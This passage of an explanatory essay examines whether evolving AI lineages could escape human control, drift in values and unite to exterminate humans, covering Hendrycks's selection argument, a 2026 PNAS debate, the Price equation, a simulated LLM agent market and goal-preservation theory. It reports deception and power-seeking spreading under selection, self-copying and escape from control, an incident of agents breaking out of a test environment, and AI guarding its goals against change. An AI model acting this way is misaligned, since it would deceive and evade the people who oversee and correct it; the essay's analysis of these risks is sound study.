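# Would AI That Evolves Over Long Periods Unite Against Humans and Exterminate Them?

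## What the claim says and where it comes from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace humans in deciding what happens on Earth. In the best-known versions, one very capable system escapes human control within days or years. In a slower version, AI systems gain influence gradually over many generations, with older systems helping to build newer ones. The systems' goals change along the way, and they eventually unite against humans and kill everyone. Science fiction writers have told stories like this for a century, and biologists, philosophers and AI researchers now debate parts of the idea in scientific journals.

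It sounds like one claim. It is really five, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. AI lineages come to evolve outside human control. (An AI lineage is a line of AI systems in which each version copies, learns from or owes its design to earlier ones.)
2. The values of these lineages change until they no longer protect humans.
3. Many AI systems act as a bloc, that is, together and as one side against humans.
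4. The bloc chooses extermination, although it could live alongside humans, confine them or ignore them.
5. The bloc has the means to carry the extermination out.

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, gives a short version of the story. It describes two future states, both run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and might take over its rival. Eventually, the stronger state "might decide to dispense with its humans altogether."

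In this example, competition explains why the state that cares less about people might win, but not why it would finally decide to kill them. A state that already spends little on its humans could continue to do so, and the step from neglect to killing needs a separate argument.

### Three endings

"Dispense with" is also vague about what happens to the people. Extermination means deliberately killing all humans, but humans could also die out as a side effect of something else. Machines that covered the world's farmland with power plants would starve people without anyone having made a decision about them. Scientific American notes that humans need oxygen and organic food while machines do not, and raises the hope that machines might therefore mine the outer planets and leave the Earth alone. But machines that don't need oxygen also have no reason of their own to keep the air breathable.

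Gradual displacement is a different scenario, in which humans lose influence through many small handovers, without anyone having to die or plan it. It is usually called gradual disempowerment. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how it might happen. At first, human overseers check an AI system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do any of this lose to companies that do. Humans might live on indefinitely without much say, but they might also become easy to exterminate or kill by accident because they would lack the influence to prevent it.

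So someone who expects humans to lose their place has not yet said that they expect humans to be extinct, let alone murdered.

### Selection, fitness and selfishness

One reason to expect machines to evolve is that evolution requires little. Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which inherit their long legs. After enough generations all the wolves have long legs, though none of them aimed at this.

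The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These conditions can apply to things that have no DNA and aren't alive. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since they will differ in goals and abilities, new versions will resemble old ones, and people will copy some more than others.

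AI systems plausibly evolve, but that alone doesn't show where their evolution leads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes populations that meet Lewontin's conditions yet don't change, because selection keeps several variants in balance.

In the case of AI, the population that evolves is made up of finished models, which companies copy, modify, use to train successors or abandon. The choices of developers, customers and regulators determine which models spread, much as prey and hard winters determine which wolves survive. Training a single model is a different process, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) both compare training to the development of a single organism rather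 than to evolution.

Inheritance also works differently in AI. A wolf cannot pass on through its genes what it learned about hunting, but a later AI model can inherit what an earlier one learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution and distinguishes it from Darwinian evolution, which it equates with selection among existing models or agents. It adds a third category with no close biological parallel, agent-directed evolution, in which the agents themselves direct the search for improvements. An AI lineage could use all three at once.

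Fitness is how fast a variant spreads compared with its rivals, so it is closer to popularity than to strength. If customers prefer a chatbot that flatters them, the flattering chatbot is fitter than the honest one. The phrase "survival of the fittest," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a claim Herbert Spencer made in 1864, makes fitness sound like strength.

Given enough time, a small advantage in fitness is enough for a variant to take over a population. In an invented example, a variant starts at 1% of a population and spreads 5% faster per generation than everything else. It makes up half the population after about 94 generations and more than 99% after 200. Reaching half takes most of a century if a generation lasts a year, but less than two years if it lasts a week. Hendrycks also counts generations instead of years, and imagines millions or billions of AI generations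 within one human lifetime. The "long period" in the scenario could therefore be short in calendar time. But the calculation holds only if the 5% advantage never goes away, and a developer who notices the variant and withdraws it ends the process at once.

The word "selfish" causes the most trouble. In evolutionary biology it means behaving in ways that spread one's own kind at others' expense, with or without any intention. Dawkins (1981) used an oak tree to explain this in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, his reply to a philosopher who had taken the word in its everyday sense. An oak that grew fewer leaves than was best for it, and so shaded nearby saplings less, would count as altruistic even though it has no feelings and calculates nothing, because the term refers only to the effect of behaviour. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males and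 don't need to understand fitness to do so. The mothers then mate again sooner, and the killers leave more cubs of their own.

A selfish AI lineage, then, need not hate people or have any plan for them. In Hendrycks's usage, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often already behaving selfishly. This is a reasonable technical usage, but it covers both putting people out of work and killing them, so showing that an AI would be selfish in this sense does not show that it would kill anyone.

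### Breeders and ecosystems

Dogs also evolved, but they do not usually harm their owners. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* attributes this to breeders, who selected strongly against aggression towards people. It defines animals as domesticated if humans control which of them breed and feral if they escape and choose for themselves, with house cats somewhere in between.

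Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction for machines in *Evolvable AI*. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and the environment determines which of them spread. The first premise of the extermination story is that AI lineages will move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

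*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay answers that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. If complete replication includes producing the chips and electricity as well as the software, no computer is close to doing it.

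Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that the transition could begin well short of that. A system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which helps it acquire further abilities, possibly including the ability to copy itself with variations that its copies inherit. They were answering the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who had accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they overstated how close it was. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique of Hendrycks, also concedes that AI systems that went feral and reproduced without supervision could pose a grave danger.

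The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether and when humans would lose control of AI reproduction. It would be easier to settle if someone could measure that loss. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems still lacks measurable thresholds, and that regulators cannot tell when a particular deployment needs controls without them.

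### Multiplying the premises

The claim can be improbable even if each of its five premises is plausible, because it needs all of them to be true. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, and they are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't affect the odds of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

But the premises are probably not independent. AI lineages that evolve outside human control have more room to change their values, and a bloc that wants people dead has a reason to acquire the means to kill them. If the first premise stays at 50% and each later one has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the result is now about 20%. These numbers are invented, like the ones before, and only illustrate how much the answer depends on the links between the premises.

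Links between the premises can also lower the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* entry explains that groups of altruists are fragile because a free-rider benefits from the others' help without helping in return, so free-riders spread. If selection makes AI systems selfish towards humans, it may also make them selfish towards one another, and so less able to hold a bloc together. If the chance of a bloc is cut to 20% for this reason and the other four premises stay at 50%, the total falls from about 3% to a little over 1%.

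Humans could also go extinct even if one of the premises fails. On the original numbers, AI lineages escape control and stop protecting humans in 25% of cases. About 3% of all cases end in deliberate extermination, which leaves about 22%. If humans die as a side effect in a fifth of those remaining cases, that adds a bit more than 4%, and the total chance of extinction rises to between 7% and 8%, while the chance of deliberate extermination stays at about 3%. Anyone who quotes a single number for "AI kills everyone" ought to say whether it covers all extinction or only deliberate extermination.

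If the same story is split into ten premises instead of five and each is given a 50% chance, the answer drops to about 0.1%, although nothing about the world has changed. The only way to avoid this is to estimate how likely each premise is once the earlier ones have come true.

### From Butler to the "organics"

The English writer Samuel Butler moved to New Zealand in 1859 and soon read Darwin's newly published *On the Origin of Species*, according to Taylor and Dorin's history of the idea of evolving machines. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. In it, Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* and concluded that humans were creating their own successors. He wrote that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped plants and animals. He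 was describing what came to be called a breeder scenario more than 160 years later.

In Butler's ending, machines keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler saw that this arrangement might not last, because machines would depend on people only until they had reproductive organs of their own, and machinery was already helping to make machinery. The letter urges humans to declare "war to the death" at once and destroy every machine. It is hard to tell how far he was joking.

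The revolt came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers rise up together and kill every human but one. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so we should expect them to take control at some stage. He cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but his argument did not depend on a revolt, and he did not mention machines killing anyone.

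Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories began to appear in 1963, a century after Butler's letter. The Berserkers are self-reproducing war machines, left over from a conflict between two long-dead species, that roam the galaxy destroying all life. Their builders designed them to do this, so their values did not have to drift first. Writers on the search for alien civilizations later borrowed the name.

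The essayists of the following decades mostly wrote about machines displacing humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). In *Robot* (1999), he described how competition among robotic companies could push the price of land and energy beyond what biological people could pay. Moravec's writing alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) warned about technologies that can copy themselves. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted a war between humans who want to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects with godlike powers, and humans who want to stop them. That war could kill billions before any artilect takes part.

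"Organics", as a word for biological people, is a term from fiction. In the *Mass Effect* video games, which began in 2007, machine characters use it for humans and every other living species, and an ancient machine fleet returns about every 50,000 years to harvest the advanced ones. Labeling everyone either an "organic" or a "synthetic" divides them into two sides before anyone has done anything.

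Fiction also added hatred. The computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) keeps the last five humans alive only to torture them. The evolutionary argument doesn't require hatred, since a lineage can spread and harm people without having any attitude towards them. The argument also doesn't require all machines to be on one side. Hendrycks's AI agents compete with one another throughout, and so do the two states in Scientific American. Even the extermination story requires only enough AI systems acting together to do the killing. Others could stay neutral, fight them for resources or defend the humans.

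## Whether selection would favour AI systems that disregard humans

Whether AI lineages would come to disregard people depends on what selection rewards. Hendrycks thinks it would reward disregard, and his case rests on two claims: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will have little reason to cooperate with humans, even if nobody wanted or designed such systems. Course slides by Hendrycks (2024) go further and call some amount of misalignment inevitable under natural selection. (A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers intended.)

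### Why looser constraints might win

The argument begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble earlier systems even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some will spread faster than others, as some web browsers did. Hendrycks recalls that Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but people switched browsers when websites stopped working properly in it. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competitor.

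Competition then weakens human control over which systems spread, as companies hand more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. At some point AI systems run the projects that build new AI systems, and humans have less say over what the next generation is like. Hendrycks thinks one careful developer cannot prevent this, because less careful developers will build systems that outcompete its own. He finds it highly improbable that a single trustworthy laboratory will discover the secret of human-level AI and sell it at a price that discourages anyone from building a rival. He accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition, which would also stop the selection.

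Hendrycks argues that AI systems with weaker constraints will win this competition. Suppose one company tells its AI "don't break the law" and another tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law." The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that helps it. It may seldom do so, but over many decisions it gains an advantage. Hendrycks expects deception and power-seeking to spread for the same reason.

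This argument assumes that the extra options have no drawbacks. If courts fine the company more than it gained, or customers leave, the looser rule becomes a disadvantage. So the argument holds only if people are bad at catching violations, and Hendrycks gives a reason to expect that. An AI system can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful, and customers who can't tell the difference will reward both.

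The change could be fast, because a system that edits its own code could go through several generations in minutes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI to bacteria, which can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different bacteria. An AI could similarly work out which abilities it needed to survive, then find and add the code for them instead of waiting for helpful mutations to arise by chance.

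Browsers have competed fiercely for users for some thirty years without becoming dangerous to them, so Lewontin's conditions plus competition are not enough to produce danger. Hendrycks could reply that people also like things that are bad for them, which is why TikTok's competitors copied its addictive short videos. He could also reply that browsers are not agents, and that his worry is about selection among systems that can act flexibly in the world on their own.

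### Reciprocity, kinship and morality

Evolution has also produced cooperation, as in ants, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not cooperate with people. He reviews the mechanisms by which altruism evolves and argues that they would not protect humans.

Reciprocity means helping those who help back, or helping in order to earn a good reputation. It works while both sides have something to offer, and humans would have less and less to offer as AI systems overtook them. Hendrycks concedes that AI systems might at first want humans in their groups, because a varied group usually makes better decisions than one expert. But once AI systems were far more capable than humans, including humans would not improve the group's decisions, just as adding toddlers would not improve a jury of adults.

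Selection for helping relatives could make AI systems generous to their own copies but not to humans. Hamilton's rule states that altruism between relatives spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is what the relative gains, and c is what the helper gives up. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so a gene for helping a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Two copies of the same AI model would have an r of 1. A human and an AI model share no inherited code, so r is 0 and no benefit to the human is large enough to satisfy the rule.

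Hendrycks does not count on moral reasoning to make AI systems care about others, though some philosophers hope that it would do so in any sufficiently intelligent agent. An agent can understand a moral argument without acting on it, and if acting on it slows an agent's spread, agents that ignore it will become more common. Even an AI that took morality seriously might conclude that humans deserve no priority over other minds.

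But dogs are gentle with their owners, even though they aren't kin and don't reason morally, because breeders chose gentle dogs. So the failure of reciprocity, kinship and morality to protect humans is a serious problem mainly if humans stop choosing which AI systems to copy.

### The Price equation

To show that natural selection doesn't depend on DNA, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in any trait from one generation to the next into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying:

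Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

- z is the trait. Let z be 1 for an AI system that ignores human interests and 0 for one that respects them. The average, z̄, is then the share of the population that ignores human interests, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation.
- w is a system's fitness, here the number of copies or successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness of the population.
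- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if systems that ignore human interests leave more successors than the others and negative if they leave fewer. Dividing it by w̄ gives the selection term.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a system and its own successors. E(w · Δz) is the average of that difference over all systems, with more weight for systems that leave more successors. Dividing it by w̄ gives the transmission term.

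The transmission term can be large for AI. Suppose careless retraining causes one in every thousand successors of systems that respect humans to ignore human interests. If systems that ignore human interests are rare at first, their share grows by about 0.1 percentage points per generation, even if they have no selective advantage. Developers can also reverse this effect by retraining systems that misbehave.

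The Price equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for every population. It can't be used to make predictions without values for w and Δz, and no one appears to have measured either for disregard of human interests. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict disaster from AI to write their argument down as a formal model. The Price equation alone does not satisfy this request, since two people who both accept it can disagree about whether the covariance is positive or negative.

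### A 1% advantage

In another invented example, a variant that ignores human interests starts at 1% of the population and spreads 1% faster per generation than everything else. At the start there is one such system for every 99 others, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The variant reaches half the population after n generations, where 1.01ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462.

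The variant spreads very slowly at first. In the first generation the selection term is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, which takes the variant from 1% of the population to 1.01%. When it makes up half the population, it gains about 0.25 percentage points per generation, 25 times as much. Reaching half takes 231 years if a new generation appears every six months, about nine years if one appears every week, and less than eight hours if one appears every minute.

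Now suppose that humans find and remove 2% of the variant's copies in each generation. Its relative fitness falls to 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so it becomes rarer. After the same 462 generations, it makes up roughly one system in 11,000. Removing just under 1% per generation would cancel its advantage. The direction of evolution therefore depends on who controls copying, and modest control is enough to reverse it if the variant's advantage is small.

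### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, researchers debated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) whether humans could keep up that modest control. The exchange began in April with *Evolvable AI*, the paper in which Müller and colleagues distinguished breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems such as Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs.

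They also doubt that a breeder scenario would last. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete.

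In the 2% example, suppose one version of the variant hides so well that humans remove only 0.5% of it per generation. Its relative fitness is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads while the rest of the variant dwindles. Starting from one system in 10,000, it reaches half the population in about 1,865 generations. But hiding may also slow this version's spread. If it does so by 1%, the version's relative fitness drops below 1 and it dwindles too. Imperfect control therefore selects for escape only if escaping doesn't slow a system's spread too much.

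Boudry's commentary followed in July, and he makes the same case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He thinks that AI has always been fully domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers all want obedient and helpful systems, to the point that many chatbots are annoyingly cautious and eager to please. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans wrote the tests used to select which of its versions produce new ones. He also argues that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories that notice it train it out of the next release.

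In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding itself can go wrong. Evaluators will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their phenotype (their observable behaviour), and such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails disastrously once in every million uses, for example, has about a 99% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. Müller and colleagues also appeal to the 1992 Rio Declaration's precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think society could collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

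In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that evaluators will see only behaviour, but replies that this was true of nearly all breeding in history. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. This reply works less well for rare disasters than for ordinary traits, because a breeder who overlooks a dangerous dog can still put it down after it bites someone, while an AI disaster may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Boudry also argues that refusing a technology can itself do harm. For example, he blames opposition to nuclear energy for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. But he leaves room for a narrower precautionary principle covering catastrophic and irreversible risks.

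The two sides disagree less about policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents and agrees that people should actively prevent the conditions in which AI could go feral. But he does not think current methods bring AI very close to those conditions.

### Many breeders

To Müller and colleagues, selection among AI systems looks more like ecology than animal breeding, and they accuse their critics of picturing a single breeder. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers the developer has published) and copy or modify it cheaply. A company may select its model for docility, but then a social media platform selects among modified versions for engagement, and criminals select for the ability to attack computers.

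Boudry answers that domestication was never centrally directed. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without meaning to breed anything, and still produced domestic crops and dogs. He adds that having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. Criminals are also breeders, and the harm they do comes from human intentions.

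One test of whether a population of AI systems is bred or wild is whether a system that nobody wants keeps running. A bred system disappears once nobody is willing to run it, while a wild one finds its own computers. By this test, Boudry is right about open-weight models, which have many competing breeders. Self-copying agents would be different, and Müller and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves.

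But many breeders together can push a population in a direction that none of them chose. Dog breeds diverged because shepherds and hunters wanted different dogs. AI customers also want different things, but nearly all of them want speed and low prices, and few will pay extra to spare strangers from harm. Adding more customers doesn't weaken selection for a trait they all want. The Price equation measures selection by the covariance between a trait and reproductive success, whether or not anyone intended it.

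An AI system could also obey its owner without having regard for humans in general. Human Progress notes that breeders selected some dogs, such as pit bulls and rottweilers, for aggression against other animals, though not against their guardians. An army could similarly select AI systems for aggression against other people. Boudry would say, reasonably, that the army is to blame, but an AI lineage could still lose any regard for people in general while remaining fully domesticated. The second premise of the extermination story could then come true before the first.

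### Intelligence and independence

One argument in the exchange is that selecting AI systems for a useful trait may also make them harder to control. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues say that humans stay in control because of their advantage in that ability. If they are right, the more successfully developers select for it, the sooner they will lose control of the systems.

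Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance, which has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that an ability can grow enormously without producing a will to escape. It applies less to general-purpose AI, because a chess program can only play chess. Finding a flaw in a computer network and persuading an administrator to open an account are useful skills for an employee, but they would also help an AI system escape. A system with these skills can be hard to control if its task goes better with less supervision, even if it has no lasting desire to dominate anyone.

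Selection on one trait can change another that nobody was selecting for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with populations of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. The agents all used the same large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, whether it was right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

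In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents lost one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. By the end, prompts in this market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator." In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from one founder.

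Selection for brevity also produced more wrong answers, though nobody had selected for them, because a model that writes out less of its working gets more sums wrong. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with random replacement instead of selection. Accuracy in that version drifted upwards, if anything, so the rewording of prompts does not explain the collapse in accuracy under selection.

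This result supports the mechanism that Müller and colleagues rely on, but not their claim that intelligence and independence go together. Brevity and error go together in Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a well-understood reason. Intelligence and independence might too, or a more intelligent system might be better at understanding and doing what people want. Boudry cites a claim that newer models score better on tests of alignment, which would favour the second possibility. But those tests measure behaviour, which Müller and colleagues don't trust. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task, in a market whose rules the researchers wrote.

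### Genes, models and whole systems

Boudry had developed his side of the dispute a year earlier in *The Selfish Machine*, written with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI evolves, but think that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which an evolving population's position depends on factors such as how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it, and that AI, though it satisfies Lewontin's conditions, is far from the region where selfishness reliably evolves.

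A population of AI systems can, however, gradually move out of domestication. Each time a company lets an AI system make a choice that an employee used to make, people direct AI evolution a little less. Hendrycks's story describes many such small handovers, with no obvious moment at which domestication ends.

*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an advanced AI could run any algorithm it chose but its code would still be subject to selection, because some code ends up existing in more copies than other code. This is true of all stored code, including spreadsheets. It shows that selection is always present, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours.

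In a different objection, the engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that developers select parameters, designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures." A modern AI product may also briefly run dozens of specialised models and then discard them, leaving no lasting individual that could have an interest in surviving. Boudry takes this up in his answer to Müller and colleagues. A moth's genes leave more copies when its wings deceive a bird, but he argues that a chatbot's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives a user.

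Drexler's distinction is real, but it doesn't rule out selfish AI components. Genes are components too, and they can be selfish because their spread depends on how whole organisms behave. The same can be true of AI components if developers keep the ones that sell. The market experiment selected only prompts, and the agents had no stake in anything, yet the behaviour of the whole population changed within 25 rounds. If a deceptive answer pleases customers and no one notices the deception, the model that gave it will have more users and perhaps more successors. Boudry's claim is more likely to be true of deception that laboratories catch.

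Drexler's argument works better against the idea that AI systems already have a survival instinct. Readers who commented on Boudry's essay objected that agents now pursue goals for longer and longer, and pointed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents pursued a goal in ways nobody authorised. For a survival instinct to evolve, agents would also have to leave more successors because they had escaped.

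### Measuring the loss of control

Nobody in this debate disputes that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous. Boudry finds it plausible that such replication will happen at some point, by accident or because someone deliberately releases a self-copying system. He expects an arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the uncontrolled ones. Müller and colleagues are more pessimistic because AI systems and humans share resources, and they expect an efficient self-replicating system to eventually divert those that people need to survive.

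Feral AI systems would at least start out domesticated. A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay observed that feral dogs differ from wolves in that they still wag their tails and would sooner lick people than bite them. Escaped AI systems might similarly keep their trained behaviour for a while. How long they kept it would depend on the strength of selection and the length of a generation. Depending on the latter, 462 generations could take anywhere from an afternoon to centuries.

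So it would help to know early when a population is slipping out of control, and Rana and Singh propose a way to check. They would assess each deployment for five properties:

1. The system can replicate or start new instances by itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself.
4. Something selects among the variants, whether test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
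5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computers or a robot.

Developers of high-impact systems would also keep lineage records of prompts, memories and model versions. They would release a system only if it passed shutdown tests they had specified in advance and stayed within fixed limits, such as not acquiring cloud computers or deploying itself without supervision.

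Counting how many of the five properties a system has would not be enough to judge how dangerous it is. The agents in the market experiment had heredity, variation and selection, and software replaced them automatically when they failed, but they were harmless because all they could do was submit an answer to a sum. An agent with no offspring but full access to a company's network could do far more damage.

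The lineage records may be the more valuable half of the proposal. They would show how many successors each variant left, which is w in the Price equation. Nobody in the PNAS exchange supplied that number. With several generations of records, a regulator could see whether variants that cut corners were gaining on the rest by 1% or losing by 1%. But the records would cover only systems whose developers kept them, and would omit any copy that had escaped.

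## Whether an AI's values would drift over long periods

Selection requires a population, but a single AI could also end up with different values after running for a thousand years. Value drift is a change over time in what an agent or lineage pursues. The extermination scenario depends heavily on it because few developers would knowingly release a system that wanted everyone dead. In most versions, the AI has to develop that wish later, and the long period gives it time to do so.

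### Five sources of drift

Imagine an AI that runs a city's water supply. Its developers trained it to provide residents with safe water at a reasonable cost. Its values, or those of its lineage, could change in five ways:

1. Copying errors. Disks wear out, so someone has to copy the AI's files to new ones, and a copy may differ from the original.
2. Continued learning. The AI keeps adjusting to feedback. If managers praise it for low bills more often than for clean water, it may come to put cost first.
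3. Successor design. Engineers, or the AI itself, build a replacement that works differently inside. They can pass on the old aims only as well as they can describe them and test for them.
4. Reflection. The AI considers whether "residents" includes people who haven't been born yet, and changes its plans according to the answer.
5. Selection. Many cities run different versions and buy more copies of the cheapest. No single version changes, but the typical one does.

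Copying errors, learning and reflection can all change the values of a single long-lived AI. Successor design requires at least two systems, one after the other, and only selection requires a population of competing variants. The Price equation has one term for selection and a transmission term that covers the other processes.

### Why an AI might guard its goals

The best-known argument against drift comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of them is to protect their utility functions. (A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers.)

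Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that loves books. A mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, might give the agent the goal of burning them. It would then spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. If the agent can foresee this, its love of books gives it a reason to prevent the change, even without a separate wish to stay the same.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The water AI should be willing to stop using chlorine if something better comes along, because chlorine was only a means. Bostrom also thinks the survival of a software agent's goals could matter more to it than the survival of any particular copy. Software agents might swap memories and skills so freely that an observer could identify them only by their final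 values. Such an AI could accept deletion if another system with the same goals kept running.

Both authors allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if the resources needed to store it would be more useful elsewhere. It might change its goals because it has a goal about them, such as becoming more compassionate. Or it might change them because of how others will react. Bostrom's example is an agent that comes to value keeping promises as an end in itself, and lets others verify this, so that they will trade with it.

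Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher example, in which an agent makes itself want to retaliate against anyone who harms it, then reveals this to deter attacks. An AI could thus acquire a motive it did not start with for violence against people. But the motive would apply only to those who harmed it, and an AI that adopted it to prevent attacks would have no reason to extend it to people who left it alone.

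The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent has definite goals to preserve. Omohundro accepts that the first systems may have goals that are only implicit in their algorithms, and he expects these systems to work out what their goals are before they modify themselves. I think this step is difficult because a vague goal can be made precise in more than one way. For example, "safe water at a reasonable cost" doesn't specify how much money a slightly lower risk of illness is worth. The water AI might settle on a figure its developers never chose and then preserve it for a thousand years.

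Humans also fit the argument only loosely, since, as Bostrom points out, people often let their values change and sometimes choose to. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström 2018) looks for weaknesses in the theory from four directions. A common objection is that a superintelligent AI would by definition be better than humans at nearly everything, including ethics, and so would reason its way to abandoning a monstrous goal. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which an agent could have without being moved by moral truths.

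### Copying without errors

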